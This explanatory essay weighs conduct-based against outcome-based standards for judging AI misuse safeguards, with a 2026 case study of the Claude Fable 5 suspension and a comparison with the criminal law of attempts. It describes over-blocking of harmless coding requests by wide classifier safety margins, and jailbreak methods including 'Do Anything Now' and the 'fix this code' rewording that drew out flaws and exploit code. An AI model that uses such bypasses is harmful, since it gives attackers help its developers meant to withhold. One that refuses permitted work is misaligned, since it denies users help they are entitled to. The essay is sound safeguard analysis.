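# Judging AI Misuse Safeguards by Refusal Bypass or by Realized Harmful Capability

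## What a misuse safeguard does and two ways to say it has failed

A misuse safeguard is any measure an AI developer takes to stop people from getting harmful help from its models. Models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some people would use those abilities to hack or make weapons. Developers therefore train their models to decline certain requests, and they add filters, identity checks and monitoring.

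None of these measures works every time, so people need a way to say when a safeguard has failed. Under a conduct-based standard, it has failed once somebody bypasses it by getting an answer it should have blocked, regardless of how useful the answer is. Under an outcome-based standard, it has failed only if somebody gains a harmful ability they would otherwise lack, or goes on to do harm. The two standards often lead to the same verdict. When they don't, the choice between them can matter a great deal, as it did in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 after a dispute with the US government over a reported bypass.

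### The layers of a safeguard

Refusal training is the layer that most users have encountered. After general training, the developer trains the model further until it declines certain kinds of requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who trains an assistant to follow a written constitution that prohibits answers that might help someone cause large-scale harm. The refusals are part of the model's own behaviour, and the right wording can sometimes get round them. Such a bypass, or jailbreak, usually adds text around the prohibited question. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a passage that users of the early ChatGPT could add to almost any question to get an answer. It was a universal bypass,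 a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. Other bypasses work for only one request or a handful.

Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model, that check its inputs and outputs. In the set-up Clymer and colleagues describe, an input classifier screens every request before the model receives it, and an output classifier examines the request and the answer together. Either one can immediately block the exchange and log it. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones, and a developer can choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set that model's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and to a user such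 a block looks like a refusal to do something reasonable.

Access checks govern who can use the model or its more dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for instance, planned to give a group of testers access to the advanced cybersecurity functions of its model GPT-6 Astra before anyone else. A developer can also tie access to subject matter. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes using classifiers to sort a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing an answer only to users whose verified credentials fit its category.

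Monitoring mostly works after the fact and across many requests rather than one. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how a user whose requests keep triggering the input filter may get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. The developer can also use the same records to find forms of misuse that nobody had planned for. Monitoring can affect the other layers too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

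These safeguards need upkeep because people keep finding new bypasses. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government body that tests AI models, puts upkeep in its own category. System safeguards stop someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards deny that person access altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep both kinds working over time. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer pays outsiders to report bypasses and retrains its models and classifiers on them every 24 hours.

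Because safeguards have so many layers, "bypassed" can mean several things. A user's prompts might overcome the model's refusal, but an output classifier might then cut off the answer. Another user might get the answer but lose their account the next day.

### From a request to harm

Suppose a man with little programming skill wants to lock a clinic's computers and demand money to release them. After he first asks an AI model for help, several more things have to happen before the clinic is harmed.

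1. Request: he asks a model for a program that encrypts other people's files.
2. Bypass: the model declines, and he rewrites the request until one version gets past the refusal training and the classifiers.
3. Usable answer: the program he receives actually runs and does what he wanted. It could just as well have been broken or too vague to use.
4. Capability gain: with the program he can do something that he could not have done with the other tools open to him. Those other tools are the baseline, and they include search engines, ready-made criminal software and other AI models.
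5. Attack attempted: he tries to get the program onto the clinic's machines.
6. Realized harm: the clinic loses records or money, or patients miss treatment. Good backups might still prevent this.

Under a conduct-based standard, a safeguard has failed once someone bypasses it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of bypass attempts that a grader counts as successful. But the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Some studies require only that the model not explicitly refuse, others that it make a real attempt at the task, and others that its answer fulfil the harmful aim of the request. This last definition goes beyond a conduct-based standard because it requires a usable answer as well as a bypass.

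Maple and colleagues built a benchmark whose graders give each reply two scores, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and another for whether it contains information that materially helps someone carry the act out. The two scores can differ widely for the same reply, since a reply can condemn bomb-making and then explain how to do it, or be willing to help but contain nothing useful.

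Even a usable answer may not be a capability gain, because the user may already have been able to get the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic defines capability gain as how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell at that time, and no other tool could find it, the gain would have been large. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same answer would give an attacker no capability gain. The verdict under an outcome-based standard can therefore change even when the model and its answer do not.

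### Capability gained and harm done

"Outcome" can mean the capability gain or the realized harm, and people who argue for judging safeguards by outcomes do not always say which they mean. If the man in the example gets his working program but the police arrest him before he uses it, the safeguard has failed by the capability test but not by the harm test.

Conversely, an attacker may do terrible damage after consulting a chatbot, having learned from it only what he could have found with a search engine. In that case, the safeguard's lapse made no difference. Anyone who judges safeguards by realized harm has to show that the model's help contributed to the harm, and so still has to assess capability gain.

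Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about the distinction in *FUSE*, a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of different models. They trace a misuse path from hazardous knowledge through bypass to actionable output, and they say that this measures potential. Realized harm also depends on factors such as the user's intent and the setting in which the model runs.

The case for counting realized harm is that harm is what people ultimately worry about, and a capability nobody uses injures no one. But injuries and losses can be counted only after they happen, which for something like a biological weapon is far too late to be the main test, whereas a developer can test for capability gain before releasing a model. One alternative is to forecast harm. Clymer and colleagues build their example around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that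 a system's risk is acceptably low. Its central claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not push expected large-scale harm above a set threshold. Expected harm is weighted by probability, so the developer can estimate it in advance, but only by working out how much more people could do with the model and how many of them would try. A harm standard applied in advance therefore rests largely on estimates of capability.

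Small differences in wording can change what counts as a failure without anyone noting it. The AI Security Institute advises developers to turn rules for users into requirements for safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users "from being able to use the model" for them. This is close to a capability test, but it lacks a baseline for what users could do without the model. If the model helped a user mount an attack they could have mounted with free software, the safeguard would still count as having failed. The institute also recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming, and a baseline would fit there.

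### The two cases in dispute

Bypass and harmful capability can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | No harmful capability gained | Harmful capability gained |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | A user asks how to make a nerve agent. The model declines and he leaves with nothing. | A thief pastes in a shop's stolen payment software and asks the model to find the mistakes, as programmers do every day. It points out a flaw that he could not have found himself. |
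| Bypass | A user gets bomb instructions out of the model through a role-play. The steps are wrong and the device could never work. | A user with no programming skill disguises a request for ransomware and gets a program that works. |

Both standards give the same result for the nerve agent and the ransomware, where the safeguard held in one case and failed in the other. The dispute is about the useless bomb instructions and the stolen payment software.

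A bypass can be useless for different reasons. The answer may be wrong, as with the bomb, or correct but available in any library. The request may also have been harmless and blocked only because it fell within the safety margin. Anthropic calls a bypass that gets only such requests through a minor jailbreak. Someone who judges by outcomes will say that none of these bypasses has made the world more dangerous, and that a developer who treats them all as failures will have trouble identifying the bypasses that matter. CNAS similarly lists what a jailbreak "unlocks" separately from how widely it works.

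The conduct-based reply is that a bypass is a failure even if the answer it produces is useless, because the same trick may later produce a useful answer to another question or from a stronger model. This argument is much more persuasive for a universal bypass, where the first answer hardly matters because many others will follow, than for a trick that works on one harmless request.

There is also material for which the quality of the answer seems irrelevant. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether jailbroken answers are correct and workable, but they accept that a model should refuse some tasks entirely. Their examples are sexual material involving children, synthesis routes for chemical or biological weapons, and threats against identifiable people. They write that their test may understate the risk on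 such tasks, and that a grader could reasonably count any answer as a failure.

The stolen payment software raises the opposite problem. The thief used no trick, and the model gave him the same help it gives honest programmers. Wybitul makes the general point that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, so a system that judges content alone will refuse some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through. The theft counts as a failure under an outcome-based standard but not under a conduct-based one, and it is hard to detect because it involved no blocked request or odd wording.

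Outcome-based schemes can also miss harm that results from a plain request, made without a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreak severity puts great weight on capability gain, but it applies only to jailbreaks that somebody has found, so it would never cover such a request.

If a model answers an openly harmful request, the answer belongs in the table's lower row even though the user needed no trick, because the safeguard should have blocked it. Maple and colleagues count such answers separately from those that an attack produced. A user who splits a forbidden project into a dozen innocent-looking questions is harder to classify. Whether he has bypassed the safeguard depends on whether the developer meant to block particular answers or to stop people from finishing particular projects.

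### Whose failure it is

"The safeguard failed" can be a judgement on the model, the system around it, the developer or the user, and these judgements can differ for the same event. Suppose a disguised request gets the model to write ransomware, but the output classifier blocks the program before it reaches the user. The model's refusal training failed, but the safeguard as a whole worked. Jin and colleagues measure a model's visible refusals separately from the provider's filtering around it.

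The distinction matters even more because, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes, a developer may offer the same model with different protections to different customers and on different platforms. A finding about one deployment can therefore be false of another. GovAI adds that current evaluations largely examine model-level safeguards and leave others, such as access controls and monitoring after release, partly unexamined.

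Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety from misuse mostly depends on context outside the model, though they make an exception for some content that is objectionable in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A model that produces sexual material involving children has failed regardless of who asked. But when a model finds a flaw in a piece of code, the request may not show whether the code was stolen, so calling the answer a failure of the model seems odd. Any fault lies with the developer for offering that kind of help without checking who was asking, and even that choice may be defensible given how many honest programmers rely on it.

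How to treat the user is a separate question from whether the safeguard failed. A man who tricks a model into giving him useless bomb instructions has gained nothing, but the developer still has good reason to close his account.

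## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported bypass

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 began when researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic said the bypass had given nobody a new ability. The two sides disagreed more about whether the model's behavior mattered than about what it had done, so the case is an unusually direct conflict between judging safeguards by conduct and judging them by outcomes. Much of the evidence is still private, though.

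### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block access to the model's hacking abilities. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction of the affair for Fortune, that the first Mythos model, which Anthropic had given to a few organisations in April, could already find unknown flaws in heavily examined software and combine them into an attack without human help.

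Before Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None found a universal bypass, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company expected people to find narrower ones. CNAS, citing the model's documentation, reports that the AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

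Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a bypass and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon, who said Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

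Accounts differ on what officials then asked of Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan say officials told it to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Anthropic kept the models running. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter forbidding the company to give either model to any foreign national anywhere without a government licence. He gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

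US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model couldn't be out.

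Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon does not appear to have published its report. The company told reporters only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Most public information about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who received a copy from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

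By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (a less capable Anthropic model) to review the code for security. Fable declined, but it complied when they changed the request to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

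As Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the same process could reveal weaknesses to an attacker. The attacker could submit another organisation's code and compare the repaired version with the original to locate the flaws, but would still have to build the attack.

Anthropic's first description of the report, on 12 June, said that a demonstration had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris may be referring to the same code when she mentions test scripts, since one obvious way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop.

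The exploit code matters because Anthropic's rules treat it differently from the rest. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of how it intends its classifiers to behave. The list treats fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use that the classifiers should allow. Finding flaws that other models can also find is a low-risk use, though the classifiers block much of it as part of the safety margin. Developing exploits is a high-risk use that Anthropic expects to block. By this list, the repairs were acceptable, but the exploit demonstration looks like something the safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic still classes the whole episode as a minor jailbreak, and the best argument for that label is that the demonstration was of so little use to an attacker.

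### The baseline test

Anthropic supports this point by comparing Fable 5 with other models. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-source model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5.

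If that is right, the answers in the report gave an attacker almost no new capability, because the attacker could have got the same help from Kimi, which no American export order can make unavailable. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it knew of no bypass of Fable that had led to a harmful result.

The test has obvious weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic ran it on its own product when it wanted that product back on sale, and its announcement lists the models but not the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. Nobody independent seems to have published a repeat, and Moussouris does not describe running one. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter that named several of the same models as capable of similar work, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so they were judging from their general experience of the models.

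The result is still easy to believe, because the flaws in the report were either already public or planted for the purpose. But if these flaws are easy enough for Haiku 4.5, they cannot show what Fable would do with a hard one. Suppose somebody submitted code with a subtle flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, and asked Fable to fix it. If Fable did, the person would have learned something they could not have learned from any other model, and the same three-word request would have produced a real capability gain.

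The blogger thezvi proposed an experiment to test whether the bypass unlocked abilities that weaker models lack. It uses real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is tries to attack the software using Fable and the Amazon technique, while others try with the two weaker models. If the Fable user does no better, the bypass gave them no advantage. Anthropic said the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the evidence it published is the comparison on the report's own examples. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a test on harder code.

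### The case for the directive

The fullest public defence of the order came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted model. He said the government warned Anthropic, but Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. The administration then acted "reluctantly", he said, and would lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and complained of a "lack of seriousness".

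This conduct-based position has merit. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, and it thought Fable could be released to the public only because of the guardrails. When a simple rewording gets past them, an official has grounds to doubt them before anyone shows damage. thezvi opposed the directive but illustrated this argument with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where what matters is that the bear got out. Criminal law similarly punishes some attempts that could never have succeeded.

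Officials also decided in a hurry. Anthropic told them on the Friday that other models could do the same things, but the company's statement was the only evidence they had. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

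People outside government also described Fable's safeguards as broken. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the restriction "was bypassed within days". Besides Amazon's claim, a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after the launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

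The bear argument holds only if the bear got out, which was the point in dispute. A request to repair code might have exposed a flaw in the safeguards, or it might be something they were designed to allow. It was also unclear what would have counted as a fix. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer can currently build. In an Axios passage quoted by Willison, a source close to the administration suggested that the remedy might just be an "attitude fix", which would be hard to test under either standard.

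One official justified singling out Anthropic by telling Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The government's position is therefore better read as a conduct-based standard that applies only above some level of capability, which is much easier to defend than treating every bypass of every model as a serious failure. This limit partly addresses Anthropic's complaint that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, since weaker models could still be released. But if some bypass of every model at Mythos level or above is bound to be found, as Anthropic and many outside experts expect, a strict version of the rule would keep all of those models off the market.

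The administration also had other reasons to be hard on Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without exemptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk and telling federal agencies to stop using its models. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The bypass may therefore have been as much an opportunity to issue the order as the reason for it.

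Amazon had a financial reason to keep quiet, since it had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and sells access to Fable through its cloud service. That makes its alarm somewhat more credible, but its motives aren't clear. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests, while the Financial Times, which he also quotes, reported that Jassy had raised concerns about frontier models in general, not an issue specific to Anthropic.

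### The case against it

Anthropic argued mostly from outcomes. It said that the bypass was narrow, the findings were minor, and other public models could match them, so recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use was not justified. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the matter, since its best model was off sale and it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares.

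Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a bypass at all. She argued that defenders depend on models to repair faulty code, explain why a repair matters and produce tests showing that it works. In her view, Fable did what a good model should do, and removing the ability would make it worse at defence. Her argument is about conduct. It holds that the safeguard didn't fail, because it was never supposed to stop that request. Anthropic moved between the two arguments. On 12 June its officials told the government that the technique did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable's safety systems, but by 30 June the company was calling it a method of bypassing them.

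If fixing code always involves finding its flaws, as Moussouris argues, then a model that finds flaws no other model can find will reveal them to anyone who asks for a repair. That hardly matters for flaws already in a public catalogue, but it could matter a lot for unknown ones in software that hospitals or banks run. She answers that security improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. She may well be right on balance, but a single report on easy flaws cannot show whether defenders benefit more than attackers.

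Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the report, and her company sells help with handling software vulnerabilities. But she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she spent years renegotiating international export controls on hacking tools. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". The administration's view of her is not evidence against her description of the experiment, and thezvi, writing a few days later, had seen nobody claim that she was lying or mistaken.

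A group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent the open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to SC Media's summary, the signatories argued that the technique only enabled secure code review, which they did not regard as an offensive capability. Many of them use these models at work, so they had lost a tool. The order also covered Mythos 5, a stronger model that Glasswing partners were using to find flaws before attackers did.

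The letter made too broad a claim when it called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. The baseline test supports only the narrower claim that other models could do what the Amazon report showed.

Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to one model, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what technical evaluations the order was based on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted a reply by 26 June. When Lutnick announced the lifting of the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but his post included no technical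 finding (reproduced in webindia123, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

### The fix and what it cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the model may still occasionally answer, but without enough detail to help an attacker. Amazon's red team helped improve the protections. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the relaunched model gives adversaries no significant new security capabilities, but she did not say that the earlier version had given them any.

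When the new classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's test. A user who repeats the Amazon experiment may therefore get much the same help from a different model. Judged by capability gain on those examples, the fix achieved almost nothing. It makes more sense as a precaution against harder cases, where someone asks Fable to repair code with a flaw that Opus would miss.

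That precaution burdens honest programmers, because the new classifier flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging more often than Fable 5's safeguards did at launch. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models, knowing that this would frustrate people, and security workers were joking about the over-blocking on launch day. Anthropic published no false-positive rate for the new classifier to compare with the 99%. AWS's technical documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on previous Claude models and advises customers to plan for refusals when building their software. If a classifier stops an answer halfway, the customer still pays for the part already written.

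A developer can launch with a wide safety margin and narrow it later. Anthropic launched Fable with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote its rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. The company said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On that view, releasing the model earlier means that users face over-blocking until the classifier improves.

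Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest the case has to an independent technical verdict, and it is awkward for the government because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick issued his order. But the public knows of the verdict only through Anthropic's brief summary, which included no data. The verdict is also about how hard the safeguards are to break, and doesn't establish how much the Amazon technique would help an attacker.

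Lutnick's reported terms for lifting the controls also do not specify how serious a bypass would have to be to justify restrictions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

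Anthropic has since begun drafting its severity scale with Amazon and other companies. While Fable was still offline, CNAS had recommended that the government set up its own standing process, in which officials would reproduce a reported bypass, try it on models from across the industry, assess the danger and then choose a response. If such a process had existed in June, someone other than Anthropic could have run the baseline test and also tried harder code.

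## What the law of attempts says about failures that cause no harm

Anthropic's own tests suggested that the Fable 5 bypass had given attackers almost nothing, while officials thought the bypass alone justified acting. Judges in criminal courts have disagreed for more than a century about a similar question, which is whether people are guilty of anything when they try to commit a crime they could never have completed. For example, a pickpocket might reach into an empty pocket, or a courier might carry snuff that he thinks is heroin. English law on the question changed three times between 1973 and 1986.

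### Why courts punish a failed crime

An attempt is an inchoate offence, meaning a crime that is complete before any harm occurs. David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989) considers the reasons for punishing attempts by comparing two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. Dee kills his man and Dum misses. They had equally wicked desires and exposed their victims to the same risk, so they seem to deserve the same punishment, and the public has the same reason to condemn them. Both have shown that other people would be safer with them in prison. The threat of punishment can deter murder only by deterring attempts, since a person who shoots makes no separate choice about whether to hit. These reasons explain why courts punish failed attempts, but not why they usually punish them less than successful ones.

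Legal theorists disagree about what makes an attempt a crime. The legal philosopher R.A. Duff calls the two camps subjectivists and objectivists in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990). Subjectivists judge a defendant by what she intended and believed. They argue mainly that liability should depend on the defendant's choices rather than on luck, an argument for which Duff cites the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth among others. An attacker whose victim happens to step aside still did everything in her power to kill, and deserves no credit for failing.

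Objectivists also consider what actually happened. They think an act should count as an attempt only if it came close enough to the complete crime to be a real attack on something the law protects. Duff describes a man who buys a powder that he believes he can refine into cocaine. The man follows the right steps, but the powder could never have yielded cocaine. A subjectivist would convict him because he would have been making cocaine if he had been right about the powder. An objectivist may reply that he never got close enough to making cocaine to be attempting it. Duff leans towards the objectivists on impossible attempts, but he leaves the argument for elsewhere.

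Both camps require the defendant to have done something, but they explain why differently. In his book *Attempts*, Gideon Yaffe argues that a person is trying to commit a crime once his commitment to it guides what he does, and that courts need an act mainly as evidence of this. Duff, in *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*, tests the idea on a man who plans to rob a shop and decides to get fit for it by eating a new breakfast cereal. On Yaffe's account, as Duff reads it, the man is already trying to rob the shop when he opens his wardrobe to get the shoes he will wear to buy the cereal, and only the lack of good evidence saves him from conviction. Duff thinks the man isn't trying yet. He argues that the act is part of the wrong itself, because criminal law should deal with what people do in the world they share with others.

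People who judge safeguards face a version of this question when they decide whether to count a bypass as a failure in itself or only as evidence that somebody could get real help later.

### Empty pockets, recovered cloth and English lace

Most courts would convict a pickpocket of attempted theft even if the pocket was empty. Weigend (1978), in *Why Lady Eldon Should Be Acquitted*, calls this factual impossibility, meaning that the pickpocket did everything that stealing requires but what he wanted was not where he expected it. English judges once disagreed, and acquitted in such a case in 1864. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Moran*, a New York appellate judge later found himself "unable to resist the reasoning" of the English courts, but the state's highest court decided that the prosecution did not have to prove there was anything in the pocket.

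Weigend calls the case at the other extreme an imaginary offence. A teaching note from Pomona College gives the example of someone who goes dancing, wrongly believing that dancing is illegal. No court can convict her, because no law prohibits dancing.

The hard cases lie between these two. In a long-debated hypothetical, Lady Eldon hides lace from British customs because she believes it is French and that she owes duty on it. The lace is actually cheap English lace, and she owes nothing. Unlike the pickpocket, she carries out her whole plan, and unlike the dancer, she is trying to break a law that exists. Weigend calls this legal impossibility, because one of the facts that make up the crime was missing. The casebook writers Kadish and Schulhofer, whose view the Pomona note summarises, treat it as an ordinary mistake of fact and would convict her. Since the same case can be labelled in different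 ways, it is safer to ask exactly what the defendant got wrong than to rely on the labels.

Even asking that question can give odd results. Kadish and Schulhofer imagine Mr Fact and Mr Law, who both go hunting on 15 October believing that it is out of season. The season actually opened on 1 October. Mr Fact knows the rule but has misread his calendar and thinks it is still September, while Mr Law knows the date but thinks the season opens in November. Only Mr Fact can be guilty of an attempt, though it is hard to see why he is worse or more dangerous than Mr Law.

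The New York Court of Appeals decided a real case much like Lady Eldon's in *People v Jaffe* (1906). Samuel Jaffe had repeatedly received goods that an employee stole from a dry goods firm, and he asked the man for a roll of Italian cloth. The employee stole it, but the firm discovered the theft and recovered the roll before it reached Jaffe. The firm then arranged with the police for an employee to deliver it anyway, and Jaffe paid about half its value, although by then it was no longer stolen property.

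Six of the seven judges held that Jaffe was not guilty even of an attempt, because the purchase he intended would not have been a crime when completed. A pickpocket who succeeds has committed theft, but Jaffe got the cloth he wanted and still had not received stolen goods. The majority added that nobody can know goods are stolen when they are not. The dissenting judge thought there was an attempt, since nobody disputed that Jaffe had meant to commit a crime.

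American courts later heard more cases of this kind involving fake drugs. Weigend describes *United States v. Oviedo*, in which a man offered an undercover agent a pound of heroin. The powder passed a field test, and a search of his home turned up two more pounds hidden in a television set, but chemical analysis showed that the powder was procaine, a harmless substance. Oviedo said he had known this. The jury didn't believe him and convicted, but a federal appeals court reversed the conviction in 1976. The judges required acts that marked his conduct as criminal without relying on what he was thinking.

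That rule is close to purely objectivist and very hard for a prosecutor to satisfy when the drugs are fake. Weigend suspects the judges misapplied their own test, given how strong the objective evidence was. He also wonders whether they privately doubted that Oviedo had been fooled.

### The English reversals

In *Haughton v Smith* (1973), police recovered a load of stolen meat before the van carrying it reached the defendant, according to a case note on the later *Anderton v Ryan*. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that he had not attempted to handle stolen goods. Its judges went further than the New York court had in *Jaffe*. According to Weigend, they revived the 1864 rule that even a thief who puts his hand in an empty pocket has not attempted to steal, and Viscount Dilhorne saw no difference between physical and legal obstacles.

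Parliament reversed this in the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. Under the Act, a person commits an attempt if he intends an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" to it, even if the facts make the offence impossible. If his intention would be criminal only on the facts as he believed them, courts must judge it on those facts. For most offences, the maximum penalty for an attempt is the same as for the complete crime.

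The wording seemed clear, but the House of Lords soon avoided applying it. Mrs Ryan had bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen, and the judges had to assume for the appeal that it was not. In 1985 a majority ruled that she was not guilty. Lord Bridge called her purchase "a perfectly proper commercial transaction" in which only the mind was guilty. He contrasted her with the pickpocket, whose hand in the pocket he regarded as a guilty act in itself. He also worried about convicting people such as an art dealer who sells a genuine Picasso that he believes is fake.

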